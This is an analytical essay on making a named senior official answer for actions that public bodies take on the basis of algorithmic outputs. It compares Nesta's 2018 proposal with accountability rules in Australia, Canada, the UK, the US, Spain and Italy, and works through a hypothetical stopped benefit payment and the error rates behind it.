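# Named Senior Accountability for Actions Based on Algorithmic Decisions in Public Bodies

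## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Public bodies use algorithms to decide, or to help their staff decide, whom to inspect, whom to pay and whom to investigate. Some of these algorithms are fixed rules, such as an income ceiling for a benefit. Others produce statistical scores, and newer ones use generative AI to write text or recommend a course of action. Busuioc (2020) noted that algorithms are also used in policing, bail and sentencing. In each case the algorithm produces an output, such as a score or a recommendation, and the public body then takes an action affecting a person based on that output. Under named senior accountability, one senior person, identified by name or by post, must answer for those actions. Australian government agencies, for instance, now appoint "accountable officials" for AI. *The three questions agencies must ask themselves to use AI responsibly*, by Gould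 and O'Brien, singles out this element of the country's policy as critical.

### Copeland's draft code

A short, plain version of the idea appeared in Britain in February 2018, in a draft code of standards for public bodies by Eddie Copeland, then director of government innovation at the innovation charity Nesta. *Nesta proposes public sector code of conduct for AI decision making* (Trendall, 2018) reported on the code on 23 February. Copeland started with the state because people can leave a company whose use of data they distrust, but cannot leave a public service that has no rival.

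Principle 8 of Nesta's *10 principles for public sector use of algorithmic decision making* proposes that a named member of senior staff, or the holder of a given job, be "formally responsible for any actions taken as a result of an algorithmic decision". Most of the other principles concern information. Staff should have a description of what each algorithm is for, public bodies should publish each algorithm's inputs and assumptions, citizens should know when an algorithm has informed their treatment, and auditors should have a copy to experiment on.

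Copeland's rationale was that leaders who know they will have to answer for a system have a strong incentive to deploy only systems whose workings and effects on individuals they sufficiently understand. This assumes that leaders expect to be questioned, would be uncomfortable admitting ignorance, and can either learn enough about the system or refuse to use it. The argument also depends on what counts as sufficient understanding. Under principle 6, Copeland conceded that auditing the code of complex modern algorithms is impractical because too few people can understand it. The understanding that principle 8 calls for would therefore have to be knowledge of what the system does, from what data, and to whom, rather than a programmer's knowledge of the code.

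Alongside the principle, Copeland asked whether such a requirement would deter public bodies from even trying algorithms, and whether anyone can, or should, distinguish an algorithmic decision from the actions that follow it. The principle depends on that distinction. Copeland wrote of an algorithmic "decision" but made the official responsible for the "actions", which implies that the two are separate and that somebody may have the power to act differently after the algorithm has decided.

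As Copeland recounted in Nesta's *20 questions for public sector use of algorithmic decision making*, some readers thought that the principles did not go far enough, and others that they would stop any public body from trying anything with AI. Several of the latter compared the code to the rule that somebody must wave a red flag in front of the first automobiles. Copeland accepted the comparison but argued that it supported the code, because the flag was a temporary answer to real uncertainty, and hundreds of rules about roads, cars and driving later replaced it. He added that an early blunder with AI could set back good uses by years, and that the British government had misjudged the public before, over identity cards and care.data, a scheme for sharing patient records.

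That is a fair defence of codes in general, but it supports principle 8 less well, because personal answerability outlasted the flag, and drivers still answer for how they drive. If the principle is right, it is probably right permanently. Neither camp had evidence about deterrence, so both were making predictions.

Tom Forth raised a different objection, that some of the principles would be just as reasonable for decisions made without an algorithm. To show this, he rewrote the first two so that every policy decision would come with a statement of its objectives and intended impact, and public bodies would publish the assumptions behind it. Copeland called this "a good and fair challenge" but gave four reasons for treating algorithms differently. A new technology may need to meet a higher standard until people have tested it. People feel, perhaps not entirely rationally, that a human decision-maker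 gives them someone to hold to account, which a machine does not automatically do. Some systems may become too complex for anyone to trace how they reached a result, as happened with the debt securities bankers built before 2008. Finally, an algorithm can spread a mistake on an enormous scale.

The last of these is the strongest. A faulty score can affect every claimant in the country overnight, while a prejudiced caseworker harms only the people whose cases they handle. This difference in scale is a reason for more care with algorithms, but it does not show that the standard itself should differ. In UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*, the House of Commons science committee held algorithmic discrimination to be as unacceptable as human discrimination. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, likewise drew on the long-standing rules of English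 administrative law, which judges developed for human officials exercising discretion. Forth did not rewrite principle 8. If he had, he would have found that something like it already existed for human decisions, since ministers and senior civil servants answer to Parliament.

Copeland then recast the principles as 20 questions and said that a public body that could not answer all of them sufficiently should not use the algorithm on live cases. The questions fall under six themes, and accountability comes under the last, as the "layer of accountability and transparency" that the body will put around the algorithm. Principle 8 placed a duty on a person, whereas the questions are for the organisation to answer, using its own professional judgement, within the law, to decide how detailed the answers should be and who needs to see them.

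After that, the named official received even less attention. Copeland soon cut the list in half in Nesta's *10 questions to answer before using AI*, because 20 were too many to be useful. In February 2020, Lord St John of Bletso commended Nesta's recommendations to the House of Lords, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Algorithms* (2020). He mentioned the written description, the auditors' test copy and an insurance scheme for victims, but not the senior person. By then Copeland no longer supported codes at all. "Let's ditch the codes", he wrote in Nesta's *Does the public sector really need a code of AI ethics?* He proposed trusting trained professionals to judge each case, with the reputational penalty for a serious mistake as their incentive. After a workshop in Helsinki, he decided that even the questions were not enough, and Nesta's *What would it take to help cities innovate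 responsibly with AI?* added project methods, a more representative mix of people and staff training.

One of Copeland's reasons for giving up on codes bears directly on principle 8. He argued that holding someone accountable for a system's results is highly problematic if nobody can understand how the system works inside. That might not matter for waste collection, but he thought complex and constantly changing algorithms were not appropriate for child protection. Yet a director who had to answer for a child protection system that nobody could explain would have good reason to reject it, which is the result Copeland wanted. His later objection is a much stronger argument against requiring every algorithm to be explainable than against making one person answer for the choice to use it.

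### What it means to be accountable

"Formally responsible" can mean several things. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a loose term for good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition. In his definition, one party, the actor, owes another, the forum, an explanation and a defence of what they did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer consequences. The forum is whoever hears the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor, an ombudsman or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and disciplinary measures to having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The definition requires that consequences be possible, not that they occur, so a forum that hears the account and approves has still held the actor to account.

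The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing information does not qualify, because no particular person has to read it or ask about it. Consulting people before a decision does not qualify either, because accountability comes afterwards, although officials who expect to be questioned may well act differently beforehand. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue, for which people praise officials, from accountability as a mechanism. Government guidance tends to blend the two. In the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, accountability means effective governance and oversight, routes to challenge decisions, clear roles, and transparency about the system. A public body could have all of these without any one official having to answer to a forum.

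Principle 8 meets about half of Bovens's definition of accountability. It specifies an actor and a subject, which is any action that follows from the algorithm, but no forum or consequences. Copeland included auditors in other parts of the code but did not make the named person answer to them, and a body could comply by entering a name in a register that nobody reads.

A stopped benefit payment shows how accountability differs from related concepts. Suppose an agency uses a score to find claimants who may have undeclared earnings. One woman scores high because the data include a month of her wages twice. A caseworker sees the score and stops her payment, and she falls behind with the rent.

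The analyst who merged the data, the supplier who built the score and the caseworker who acted on it all helped to cause the harm. The newspapers may blame the minister, who had never heard of the score, without giving the minister a hearing. Liability is exposure to a legal consequence, and here it would probably fall on the agency, which might have to repay the money or pay damages. The insurance scheme in Copeland's principle 9 could compensate the woman without anyone having to explain the decision. The accountable person must go before a committee or an ombudsman, explain why the agency approved the score and what checks it made, answer questions, and risk a reprimand or worse. That person might be a director who never touched the woman's file. If the committee concluded that the director had done everything properly, the director would still have been fully accountable without being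 to blame. The categories can overlap, since a court that decides liability is also a forum for accountability.

### Many hands

In the original story, the score was decision support because it informed a choice that a person then made. If software instead stopped the payment overnight because the score had passed a threshold, the agency would have made a fully automated decision, one that takes effect with no meaningful human involvement. In the article that introduced the 20 questions, Copeland thought that few public decisions suited full automation, and added that a human in the loop is little use if the person expected to use the algorithm cannot know how it works. The difference matters for accountability because it changes whose conduct has to be explained. With full automation, questions go straight to the people who chose the threshold and approved the system. With decision support,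 the caseworker who made the final choice is easy to single out, despite often having the least say over the design.

In either version, many people contributed. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts that runs from the system's conception through its use and consequences to any investigation. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected two usual solutions, placing responsibility on the top of the hierarchy or spreading it over the whole group, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and willed.

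Responsibility becomes harder to trace over time because officials move on before anyone can see that their rules worked badly. An organisation's conduct then comes from what Bovens called "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He set out four strategies for a forum that faces this problem. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, which avoids having to identify the individuals responsible. It can call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which seldom seems fair outside a small cabinet. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution, which Bovens thought was the most morally adequate strategy.

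Principle 8 looks like the second strategy applied to a single system, and it is open to the same standard objection, that the penalty may bear no relation to what the person did. Thompson (2014) made a version of this objection in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, arguing that accountability and responsibility should correspond because incentives work poorly on people who do not believe they contributed to the outcome. He also observed that when a leader ritually "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers little and the search for those who erred stops early.

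Yet the same article contains the best case for naming someone. Thompson proposed designating particular people, in advance, to oversee an organisation's structure, watch for defects and make or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, "we will know whom to blame", even when many people contributed to the failure itself. On this reading, the director in the benefits case answers for the director's own conduct, meaning whether anybody tested the score before launch and whether anybody looked at the errors afterwards. Ignorance is a limited excuse. Thompson held that a competent official need not foresee a particular subordinate's particular mistake but should expect the common patterns of fault, and errors in merged data are surely one of those. However, he thought the task needed new offices, with people specifically charged to do it. Adding it to an existing officer's job description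 would not be enough, which is hard to square with principle 8.

### What departments already have

In British central government, someone senior is already accountable for every algorithm, at least formally. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability* describes the convention that secretaries of state are accountable to Parliament for the whole of their department. They must explain what is happening there, may have to correct failures or apologise, and in grave cases should resign. Each department also has an accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary, its top civil servant. According to the UK Government's *Public spending the accountability framework*, Parliament holds the accounting officer to account for the organisation's resources, and the officer is personally responsible for the propriety, regularity, value for money and feasibility of its spending. The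 National Audit Office's *Accountability for Taxpayers money* (2016) describes the duty as also covering the department's management, and notes that the same official's primary responsibility as permanent secretary is to serve the minister.

The minister and the accounting officer both answer for the case of the woman whose payment stopped, but neither is likely to know that the score exists. The minister answers for everything the department does. The accounting officer's duties centre on money and management, and a score can be regular, feasible and cheap while treating some claimants unjustly. A senior official named for one system would be close enough to know its details, would be in place before anything went wrong, and would answer for how the agency treated people as well as for what it spent.

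Parliament has accepted something similar for large projects, whose senior responsible owners now account to it directly. In *One Man Two Governors*, the Better Government Initiative objects that this change diluted permanent secretaries' personal accountability for every activity in their departments. The same could happen with algorithms if permanent secretaries can refer questions about the score to the named official. The government's position on a related reform is that accountability at one level does not reduce accountability at another. Nick Thomas-Symonds, the Cabinet Office minister, wrote in Parallel Parliament's *Permanent Secretaries* (2026) that a new accountability framework for permanent secretaries left cabinet ministers' responsibilities unchanged. This has not always held in practice. When Boris Johnson was prime minister, the Institute for Government complained that he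 was allowing officials to take the blame for everything that went wrong.

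## Who is named, and what they answer for

Copeland's principle 8 left most details of the appointment open. Governments that have since written such rules have had to decide how many people to name, who can see the names, and what those people answer for. The rules differ most on the last choice, which is also the most important.

### Choices in naming someone

A personal name tells a forum whom to call, but it goes out of date as soon as that person changes jobs. A post lasts longer, although anyone investigating a three-year-old decision then has to find out who held it at the time. The Digital Transformation Agency, which writes the Australian government's rules on AI, publishes the names of its own two accountable officials. At some point it replaced one of them, its chief technology officer, with its AI branch manager, but it didn't update the list of duties below the names. In a copy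 tracked to May 2026, that list still gave the chief technology officer primary responsibility for two areas of the policy. The National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA) identifies its accountable official by post, as the Chief Information Officer. The most useful record would probably give both the name and the post, with the dates on which each person took over and left.

Naming several people is reasonable when no single official controls both the service and the technology, but the people named can blame each other after a failure. In the case of the woman whose benefit stopped because the data included a month of her wages twice, the director of data could argue that the score's owner should have tested for duplicates, and the score's owner could reply that the data were somebody else's job. Both might be right. An agency can divide the work without bringing back this problem of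 many hands if one person still answers for the whole.

An unpublished name can still support accountability if the forum has access to it, as the official's employer or an auditor would. It does little for the woman herself or for a journalist, who has to ask the agency and may hear back only from the press office. One fair defence of keeping names internal is that junior staff should not attract public anger over systems that their superiors approved. This defence is weaker for more senior officials, and principle 8 concerns only senior staff.

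The official can answer for a policy, a system or an individual decision. Answering for a policy means showing that the agency followed its own rules on algorithms, for instance by keeping a list of them. Answering for a system means explaining why the agency adopted it, what tests it passed and how many mistakes it has made. Answering for a decision means explaining what the agency did in a single case, for instance why it stopped one woman's payment.

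No director can consider a hundred thousand payments one by one. So although Copeland's word "actions" suggests individual decisions, the sensible reading is that the director answers for all of a system's actions together, including what happened to the people whose cases it got wrong. On that reading, a rule passes Copeland's test if a forum could ask the named official about the stopped payment and "we completed the assessment" would not be a sufficient reply.

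### Australia

The first version of Australia's AI policy took effect on 1 September 2024. The current version, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), replaced it on 15 December 2025. It applies, with some exceptions, to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth rather than separate corporations.

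Under both versions of the policy, each agency must appoint one or more accountable officials (AOs). At first, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* made them accountable for implementing the policy, with the proviso that it "does not make AOs responsible for the agency's AI use cases". An agency could add to their duties, but one that did not could comply in full for more than fifteen months without anyone being accountable under the policy for any particular system.

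The Digital Transformation Agency's current *Standard for accountability* no longer includes the proviso, but the accountable official's duties have hardly changed. The official implements the policy, notifies the Digital Transformation Agency of high-risk uses, responds to its requests for information, takes part in cross-government forums and keeps up with new requirements. An agency may give the role to one person or to the chair of a body, split it among several officials, or attach it to an existing job such as chief data officer. The holder should have enough authority and influence to drive the policy's implementation. The duties are those of a compliance manager, so if a committee asked about the stopped payment, the official could properly refer the question to somebody else.

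Since December 2025, the policy has also required each use of AI within its scope to have an accountable use case owner. The owner registers the use with the accountable official, carries out an impact assessment, monitors and evaluates the system, and reviews the assessment when necessary. Owners should also ensure that records show how the system was designed, deployed and changed. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies twelve months from the policy's start, until 15 December 2026, to appoint owners and set up a register of them. For existing uses that have not been assessed, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* gives agencies until 30 April 2027 to determine which fall within the policy and to apply its requirements to them.

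The owner is much closer than the accountable official to what happens to people. The owner has to monitor whether the system is operating as intended and whether the agency is managing its risks. A system that counts wages twice when it calculates a score is not operating as intended, so the owner could have to explain why nobody noticed. But this duty does not cover the caseworker's decision to stop the payment unless the agency counts that decision as part of the use case.

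The role can also be diluted. Agencies can split it between business and technology areas, and the Digital Transformation Agency recommends that they consider sharing it. An owner can delegate the required actions to other suitable staff. Presumably the owner still answers for the result, but this is not stated in the standard. An owner also does not have to be senior. Owners must know the policy and the country's AI ethics principles, and should have, or be able to get, the skills to identify risks. For high-risk uses, they must be able to identify and manage risks themselves. A capable middle manager could meet all of these requirements, so the person closest to the system may not be the senior person Copeland had in mind.

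Under a separate requirement, an agency must govern high-risk uses through a designated board or a senior executive, who receives a review at least once a year. For medium-risk uses, the agency only has to consider doing so. If it chooses a board, no individual at the senior level answers for the system.

The owner's name and email address go into an internal register, alongside a description of the system, its risk ratings and the date of its last assessment. Agencies must share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, so one outside body can see who owns each system, which many countries lack. But the Digital Transformation Agency is a weak accountability forum, because agencies report a high-risk use only after deciding to deploy it, and the stated purpose of reporting is to help government reduce risks and keep an overall picture, not to prevent adoption.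 The standard sets no penalty for officials or owners who neglect the role. They would presumably face ordinary public service discipline.

One agency, the Digital Transformation Agency, does identify a forum. According to its *AI transparency statement*, each of its own AI uses has a system owner and an executive sponsor, who are both accountable to the agency's Executive Board. Together they are responsible for legal compliance, for monitoring, and for identifying and reducing harm. On paper, this is better than the arrangement the agency requires of others, because it covers harm to people as well as paperwork and makes a senior person responsible alongside the technical one. However, the forum is still internal, and two people share the duty.

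The register is also limited by its list of technologies, which consists of generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. A fixed formula that stops benefits above a certain income would not obviously fit any of these, however many people it affected. Copeland's principle would cover it, because it concerned algorithms of every kind.

The Australian government has also added chief AI officers. Social Cyber's editorial *AI “Accountable Officials” In the APS* describes the plan, under which Australian Public Service agencies were to appoint the officers from their existing senior leadership by July 2026. The officers lead strategy and adoption, while accountable officials provide governance and oversight. One executive may hold both jobs. Social Cyber warned that combining these jobs with an existing technology post could leave too little attention for AI,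 and that separating them could make it unclear who answers for results. It also pointed out that agencies had to settle their position on AI within six months of December 2025, before some of the officers who would carry it out were appointed.

Combining the roles also creates a conflict of interest, because an executive whose job is to increase the use of AI has a reason to go easy on the same systems when overseeing them. Separating the roles avoids this conflict but adds one more person to whom a question can be passed. Social Cyber's remedy was a dedicated system of monitoring, performance audit and reporting, which would provide something closer to a forum.

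### Canada

Canada named a senior official earlier, and gave that official a longer list of duties. Its rules took effect in April 2019, with compliance due a year later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the text that applied until June 2025, assigns responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that uses the system, "or any other person named by the Deputy Head". A deputy head is a department's top civil servant, and an assistant deputy minister is usually one rank below. This is a good default because it picks the person who runs the service rather than whoever runs its computers, and it applies even if nobody is appointed.

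The directive also covers technology that assists or replaces human judgment in an administrative decision, including rules-based systems, so the caseworker's score and the overnight cut-off would both fall under it. The assistant deputy minister must complete and publish an impact assessment, test the data and model for bias, monitor outcomes, consult lawyers, train staff and tell people how to challenge a decision. At higher impact levels, the official must also ensure that anyone refused a benefit receives an explanation.

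The impact assessment assigns each system to one of four levels, from little or no impact at Level I to very high impact at Level IV, and the level determines who has to approve the system. In that text, Levels I and II needed no approval, Level III needed the deputy head's approval, and Level IV needed approval from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees government administration. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve the first two levels and left the other two unchanged.

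It is sensible to require a more senior person to put their name to a system that can do more harm, but how well this works depends on how the system is scored. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 75. Level II ends at 50% and Level III at 75%. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may take 15% off its risk score.

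Suppose the benefits score receives 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III and means the deputy head must approve it. If the department has good mitigation, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where it no longer needs the deputy head's approval. With the same deduction, a system would need about 151 of the 169 risk points before the Treasury Board had to approve it. A department that does not know the answer to a question should select the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it means that a department can need approval from someone less senior because it does not know the answer.

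The assessment records the assistant deputy minister's name, and departments must publish its final results on the government's open data site. Anyone can therefore look up a senior official's name in Canada, which Australia does not make possible for individual systems.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability among the improvements. The 2024 draft, which gives a fair idea of what officials wanted, replaced "any other person" with "any other senior official" so that a deputy head could not name someone junior. It also required the official to approve the impact assessment as well as complete it, and the current tool refers to such approval. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records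 to find and correct problems. Doing so would have caught the double-counted wages sooner than any assessment before launch.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended, on one slide, that the assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance. The wording proposed beside it is milder. The official would approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive's requirements, and the department would send it to the Secretariat before launch. A summary leaves more room for careful phrasing than a signed statement of compliance, which can turn out to be false. The Secretariat would still receive an account from a named person before the system affected anybody.

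Canada has also been more explicit than Australia about the consequences of failure. Before the amendments, the directive allowed any measure open to the Treasury Board under the Financial Administration Act, and referred to separate lists of consequences for institutions and individuals. The 2024 draft left that section out. This may have changed little, because the Act and the lists exist independently of the directive, but officials reading the draft would not have been reminded that they could face consequences personally. Mabkhout observes in *Directive* that government directives are not truly legally binding, and uses this one as the example. A breach is therefore mainly a matter between the department and the Treasury Board, and the woman might struggle to rely on it in court.

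Canada comes close to meeting Copeland's test. The assistant deputy minister answers for steps rather than actions, and one who had completed every step could claim to have complied even if the payment was wrong. But some of the steps, such as monitoring outcomes and explaining refusals, concern what the department does to people and would be hard to carry out well without knowing something about the action itself.

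### The United Kingdom

The strongest British wording is in the UK government's 2021 *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making*. Under its third point, departments are to assume that a minister should agree to every significant automated decision, and that every major process or service they consider automating should have a senior owner.

According to the explanation underneath, the first half means that ministers must sign off each process or service in which an algorithm makes significant decisions, not each case. Taken literally, it would be impossible to follow, since no minister could agree thousands of benefit decisions a day. A minister who had signed off the score could not claim to be unaware of it.

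The senior owner should have "a coherent and whole-system understanding" of the process, and is responsible for ensuring that the department takes the measures needed to stop the algorithm causing unintended harm. *Automated decision-making by public bodies*, a law firm's note on the framework by Whittaker, calls Canada's rule a similar requirement. Both rules pick the same kind of official, but Canada's has a list of tasks to complete, while the British owner has a result to achieve. A British owner who had done every task on Canada's list would still have to explain why the woman lost her rent money. Of all the rules for named senior officials, the British one is closest to principle 8.

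The framework is weak because it is only guidance, with no penalty, no public list of owners and no stated forum for accountability other than the minister whom the owner advises. It is also out of date. The UK government last updated it in November 2023, and it still refers departments to Article 22 of the data protection rules on fully automated decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that more permissive articles replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026.

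Newer guidance requires more named roles but is less clear about who answers for harm. Under the UK Government's ethics framework, updated in December 2025, a project team must name a senior responsible owner as the primary risk owner. It must also name a data owner, a data steward, a data custodian and an AI asset owner. The senior responsible owner makes sure the project meets a real need and remains viable. The AI asset owner is responsible for the system's outputs, including its predictions. People remain responsible for the decisions they make with an AI system's help, and the public body remains responsible for algorithm-assisted decisions and their impacts.

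Under this scheme, a different party answers for each stage of the stopped payment. The data owner answers for the duplicated wages, the AI asset owner for the high score, the caseworker for stopping the payment, and the department for the effect on the woman. Each allocation is reasonable by itself, and a team that followed them would have good records for an investigator. But the senior responsible owner, who has the most authority, answers for the project's risks in general, while a junior caseworker and the department answer for the action. The most promising way to connect the senior owner to the action is to read "primary risk owner" broadly, so that harm to claimants is one of the risks that person owns.

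Publication depends on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools to the public. Central departments must use it, as must arm's length bodies that provide public services or deal regularly with the public. It is only recommended for councils and other public bodies. The template has a field for the senior responsible owner, but published records typically give a job title there, so a reader can learn which post was in charge but not always who held it. The standard does not make that person accountable for anything further.

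### The United States

American federal agencies have officers whose duties cover the whole agency. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, gave the head of each agency 60 days to keep or appoint a chief AI officer. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that had created similar posts, and the White House can withdraw it just as it did the earlier one.

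The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to apply minimum safeguards to these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. They were required to stop using systems that did not comply. The impact assessment includes a step called risk acceptance, in which someone in the agency must accept the remaining risk.

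The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after determining in writing that applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget. This creates a small but real form of accountability, because a known official must record the decision and the reasons for it, and an outside body can question them. It also applies when an agency knowingly goes without a protection, which is when an official has the most to explain.

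The chief AI officer's accountability does not extend to actions. If the benefits agency had applied every safeguard, the officer would have nothing in particular to justify about the stopped payment. The person who accepted the risk agreed in advance that some errors were tolerable, so the memorandum would be stronger if it made that person, rather than the chief AI officer, the main one to question when errors occur.

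### Spain and Italy

Spanish and Italian statutes both attach responsibility to the administrative act itself, but one does so from the start of the process and the other from the end.

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 covers acts that an administration carries out entirely by electronic means, with no public employee directly involved. Before using such a system, the administration must establish which body or bodies will handle its specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, the audit of the system and its source code. It must also state which body is treated as responsible in a legal challenge. For state bodies, Royal Decree 203/2021 also requires the head of the competent body to authorise the automation by a resolution and publish that resolution on the body's official website.

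If Spanish software stopped the woman's payment overnight, she would know which body to challenge, and that body would have to answer for the decision before a court or higher authority that could annul it. But the law identifies a body, not a person. Although the head who signed the resolution is easy to find, the challenge concerns whether the act was lawful, and the head need not appear or explain anything. The article also does not apply once an employee takes a direct part, so it might not cover a case in which a caseworker merely clicked "confirm".

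Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, covers the cases that the Spanish rule omits. Public administrations may use AI only in a supporting role, and must respect the decision-making power of the person, who remains solely responsible for the decisions and proceedings that involve AI. This is the most direct of these rules about actions. An official who stops a payment because of a score is solely responsible for stopping it.

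Making one person solely responsible is a problem because article 14 does not require that person to be senior. In routine work it will often be the official who signs the decision, and that official did not merge the data, choose the supplier or set the threshold. Thompson's objection to punishing leaders for what others did applies at least as strongly to a caseworker at the bottom of the hierarchy. Italian managers may still answer for the choice of system under general rules on public employment, but article 14 gives them no specific duty to do so. The article assigns responsibility for the action, as principle 8 asks, but does not assign it to a senior person.

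The table sets the rules side by side. For Canada, the consequences are those in the text that applied until June 2025.

| Rule | Who | Answers for | Who can see the name | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: accountable official | One or more officials, or the chair of a body | Implementing the AI policy | Digital Transformation Agency; some agencies publish it | No specific penalty |
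| Australia: use case owner | One or more staff, of any rank | Assessing and monitoring one use of AI | The agency and the Digital Transformation Agency | No specific penalty |
| Canada: 2019 directive, as amended | Assistant deputy minister, or the deputy head's nominee | Required steps for one system, including monitoring outcomes | The public, through the impact assessment | Treasury Board measures against institutions or individuals |
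| UK: 2021 framework | Senior owner, with a minister's agreement | Preventing unintended harm from a process | No public list | No specific penalty |
| UK: 2025 guidance | Senior responsible owner, plus owners of data and outputs | The project and its risks | The public, usually by post, where the transparency standard applies | No specific penalty for individuals |
| US: M-25-21 | Chief AI officer, and whoever accepts the risk | AI governance, waivers and accepted risks | Agencies commonly publish the chief AI officer's name | The agency stops using the system |
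| Spain: article 41 | A body, not an individual | Fully automated acts, if someone challenges them | The public, for state bodies | A court or higher authority can annul the act |
| Italy: article 14 | The person who takes the decision, of any rank | Each decision made with AI support | Usually the person affected, from the decision itself | General rules on officials' liability and discipline |

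## Where the algorithm's output ends and human action begins

Spain's article 41 stops applying once an employee takes a direct part in a decision, while Italy's article 14 makes that employee solely responsible for it. Both rules require somebody to work out which parts of a decision came from the algorithm and which came from a person, and Copeland asked whether anyone could. One way to try is to trace the wage data of the woman whose benefit stopped, from her employer's payroll to her appeal, and separate what a computer calculated from what a person decided.

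### From payroll to appeal

The chain starts with software that matches employers' wage records to claimants and adds up the months. People decided which records to use, what counts as a match and whether to check for duplicates. Nobody checked for duplicates, so the software counted one month twice. The head of the data team could answer for the matching rule, and whoever approved the use of wage records could explain why the agency thought them reliable enough.

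A model then gives each claim a score, say from 0 to 100, according to how closely it resembles earlier cases of undeclared earnings. The score therefore depends on which earlier cases somebody selected. If they came from investigations that staff opened on a hunch, the score partly reflects what staff used to find suspicious. The supplier can explain the method, but only the agency can explain why it accepted those cases as a fair guide.

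Setting the threshold involves almost no computation. Suppose a person scores 83 and the software flags everyone above 80. Nothing in the data makes 80 the right number. A manager may have weighed missed fraud against false suspicion, or chosen a number of flags that the investigation team could handle. The manager may also have kept the supplier's default, which is a choice too. Because the threshold determines how many innocent people the agency is willing to investigate, setting it is a policy decision, and a senior person should answer for it.

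The software next turns the flag into a recommendation on the caseworker's screen. The same score of 83 could appear as "high risk, suspend payment" or "check earnings with claimant", depending on what the screen's designer chose. The wording may also affect which choice feels safer to the caseworker, a possibility Alex Albright's study of bail judges examines.

When most people talk about a human in the loop, they mean the case decision. The caseworker can stop the payment, leave it alone or ask the woman for a payslip, and can answer for that choice. But the caseworker's managers decided how many minutes each case gets, whether the wage records are visible, and whether staff must write down their reasons only when they disagree with the software.

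The payment system then withholds the money and sends a letter. Someone in charge of the service decided that this happens immediately rather than after two weeks' notice, and that it affects the whole payment rather than just the disputed part. Another official may review the case on appeal, but the error can survive if that official sees only the same score, calculated from the same double-counted wages. The head of appeals could answer for what reviewers see, and the head of the service for whether the payment resumes during the appeal and whether anyone corrects the data after successful appeals.

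If software stops payments overnight, no caseworker makes a decision, but the other human choices remain. Somebody still wrote the rule that a score above 80 stops the payment, and that rule settled the woman's case and every similar case in advance. Full automation therefore moves the human decision earlier and makes it general, which is the kind of decision senior people usually make.

Officials need records to answer for any of these steps. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that organisations often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the thresholds, configuration or model version that shaped a particular result. An official questioned in the autumn about a payment that stopped in the spring might be unable to establish which version of the system flagged it.

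### What the threshold does to innocent people

A hypothetical example shows why the choices made around the caseworker matter so much. Of 100,000 claimants, 1% commit fraud. The tool correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudsters (80%) and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claimants (5%), so about six in seven of the people it flags are innocent.

This happens because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudsters. A supplier could truthfully describe this tool as about 95% accurate, because it classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 people correctly, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

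If the agency stops every flagged payment, it harms 4,950 innocent people. A careful review that clears 90% of them leaves 495, while a rushed review that clears only 30% leaves 3,465. The table also shows a stricter threshold, at which the tool flags 60% of fraudsters and 1% of everybody else. For simplicity, it leaves out the possibility that reviewers clear a fraudster by mistake.

| Arrangement | Fraudsters stopped | Innocent people stopped | Share of stopped payments that are fraudulent |
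|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every flagged payment | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Careful review | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| Rushed review | 800 | 3,465 | 19% |
| Stricter threshold, no review | 600 | 990 | 38% |

With the stricter threshold and no review, the agency harms far fewer innocent people than with the original threshold and a rushed review, but it misses 200 more fraudsters. No caseworker is in a position to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

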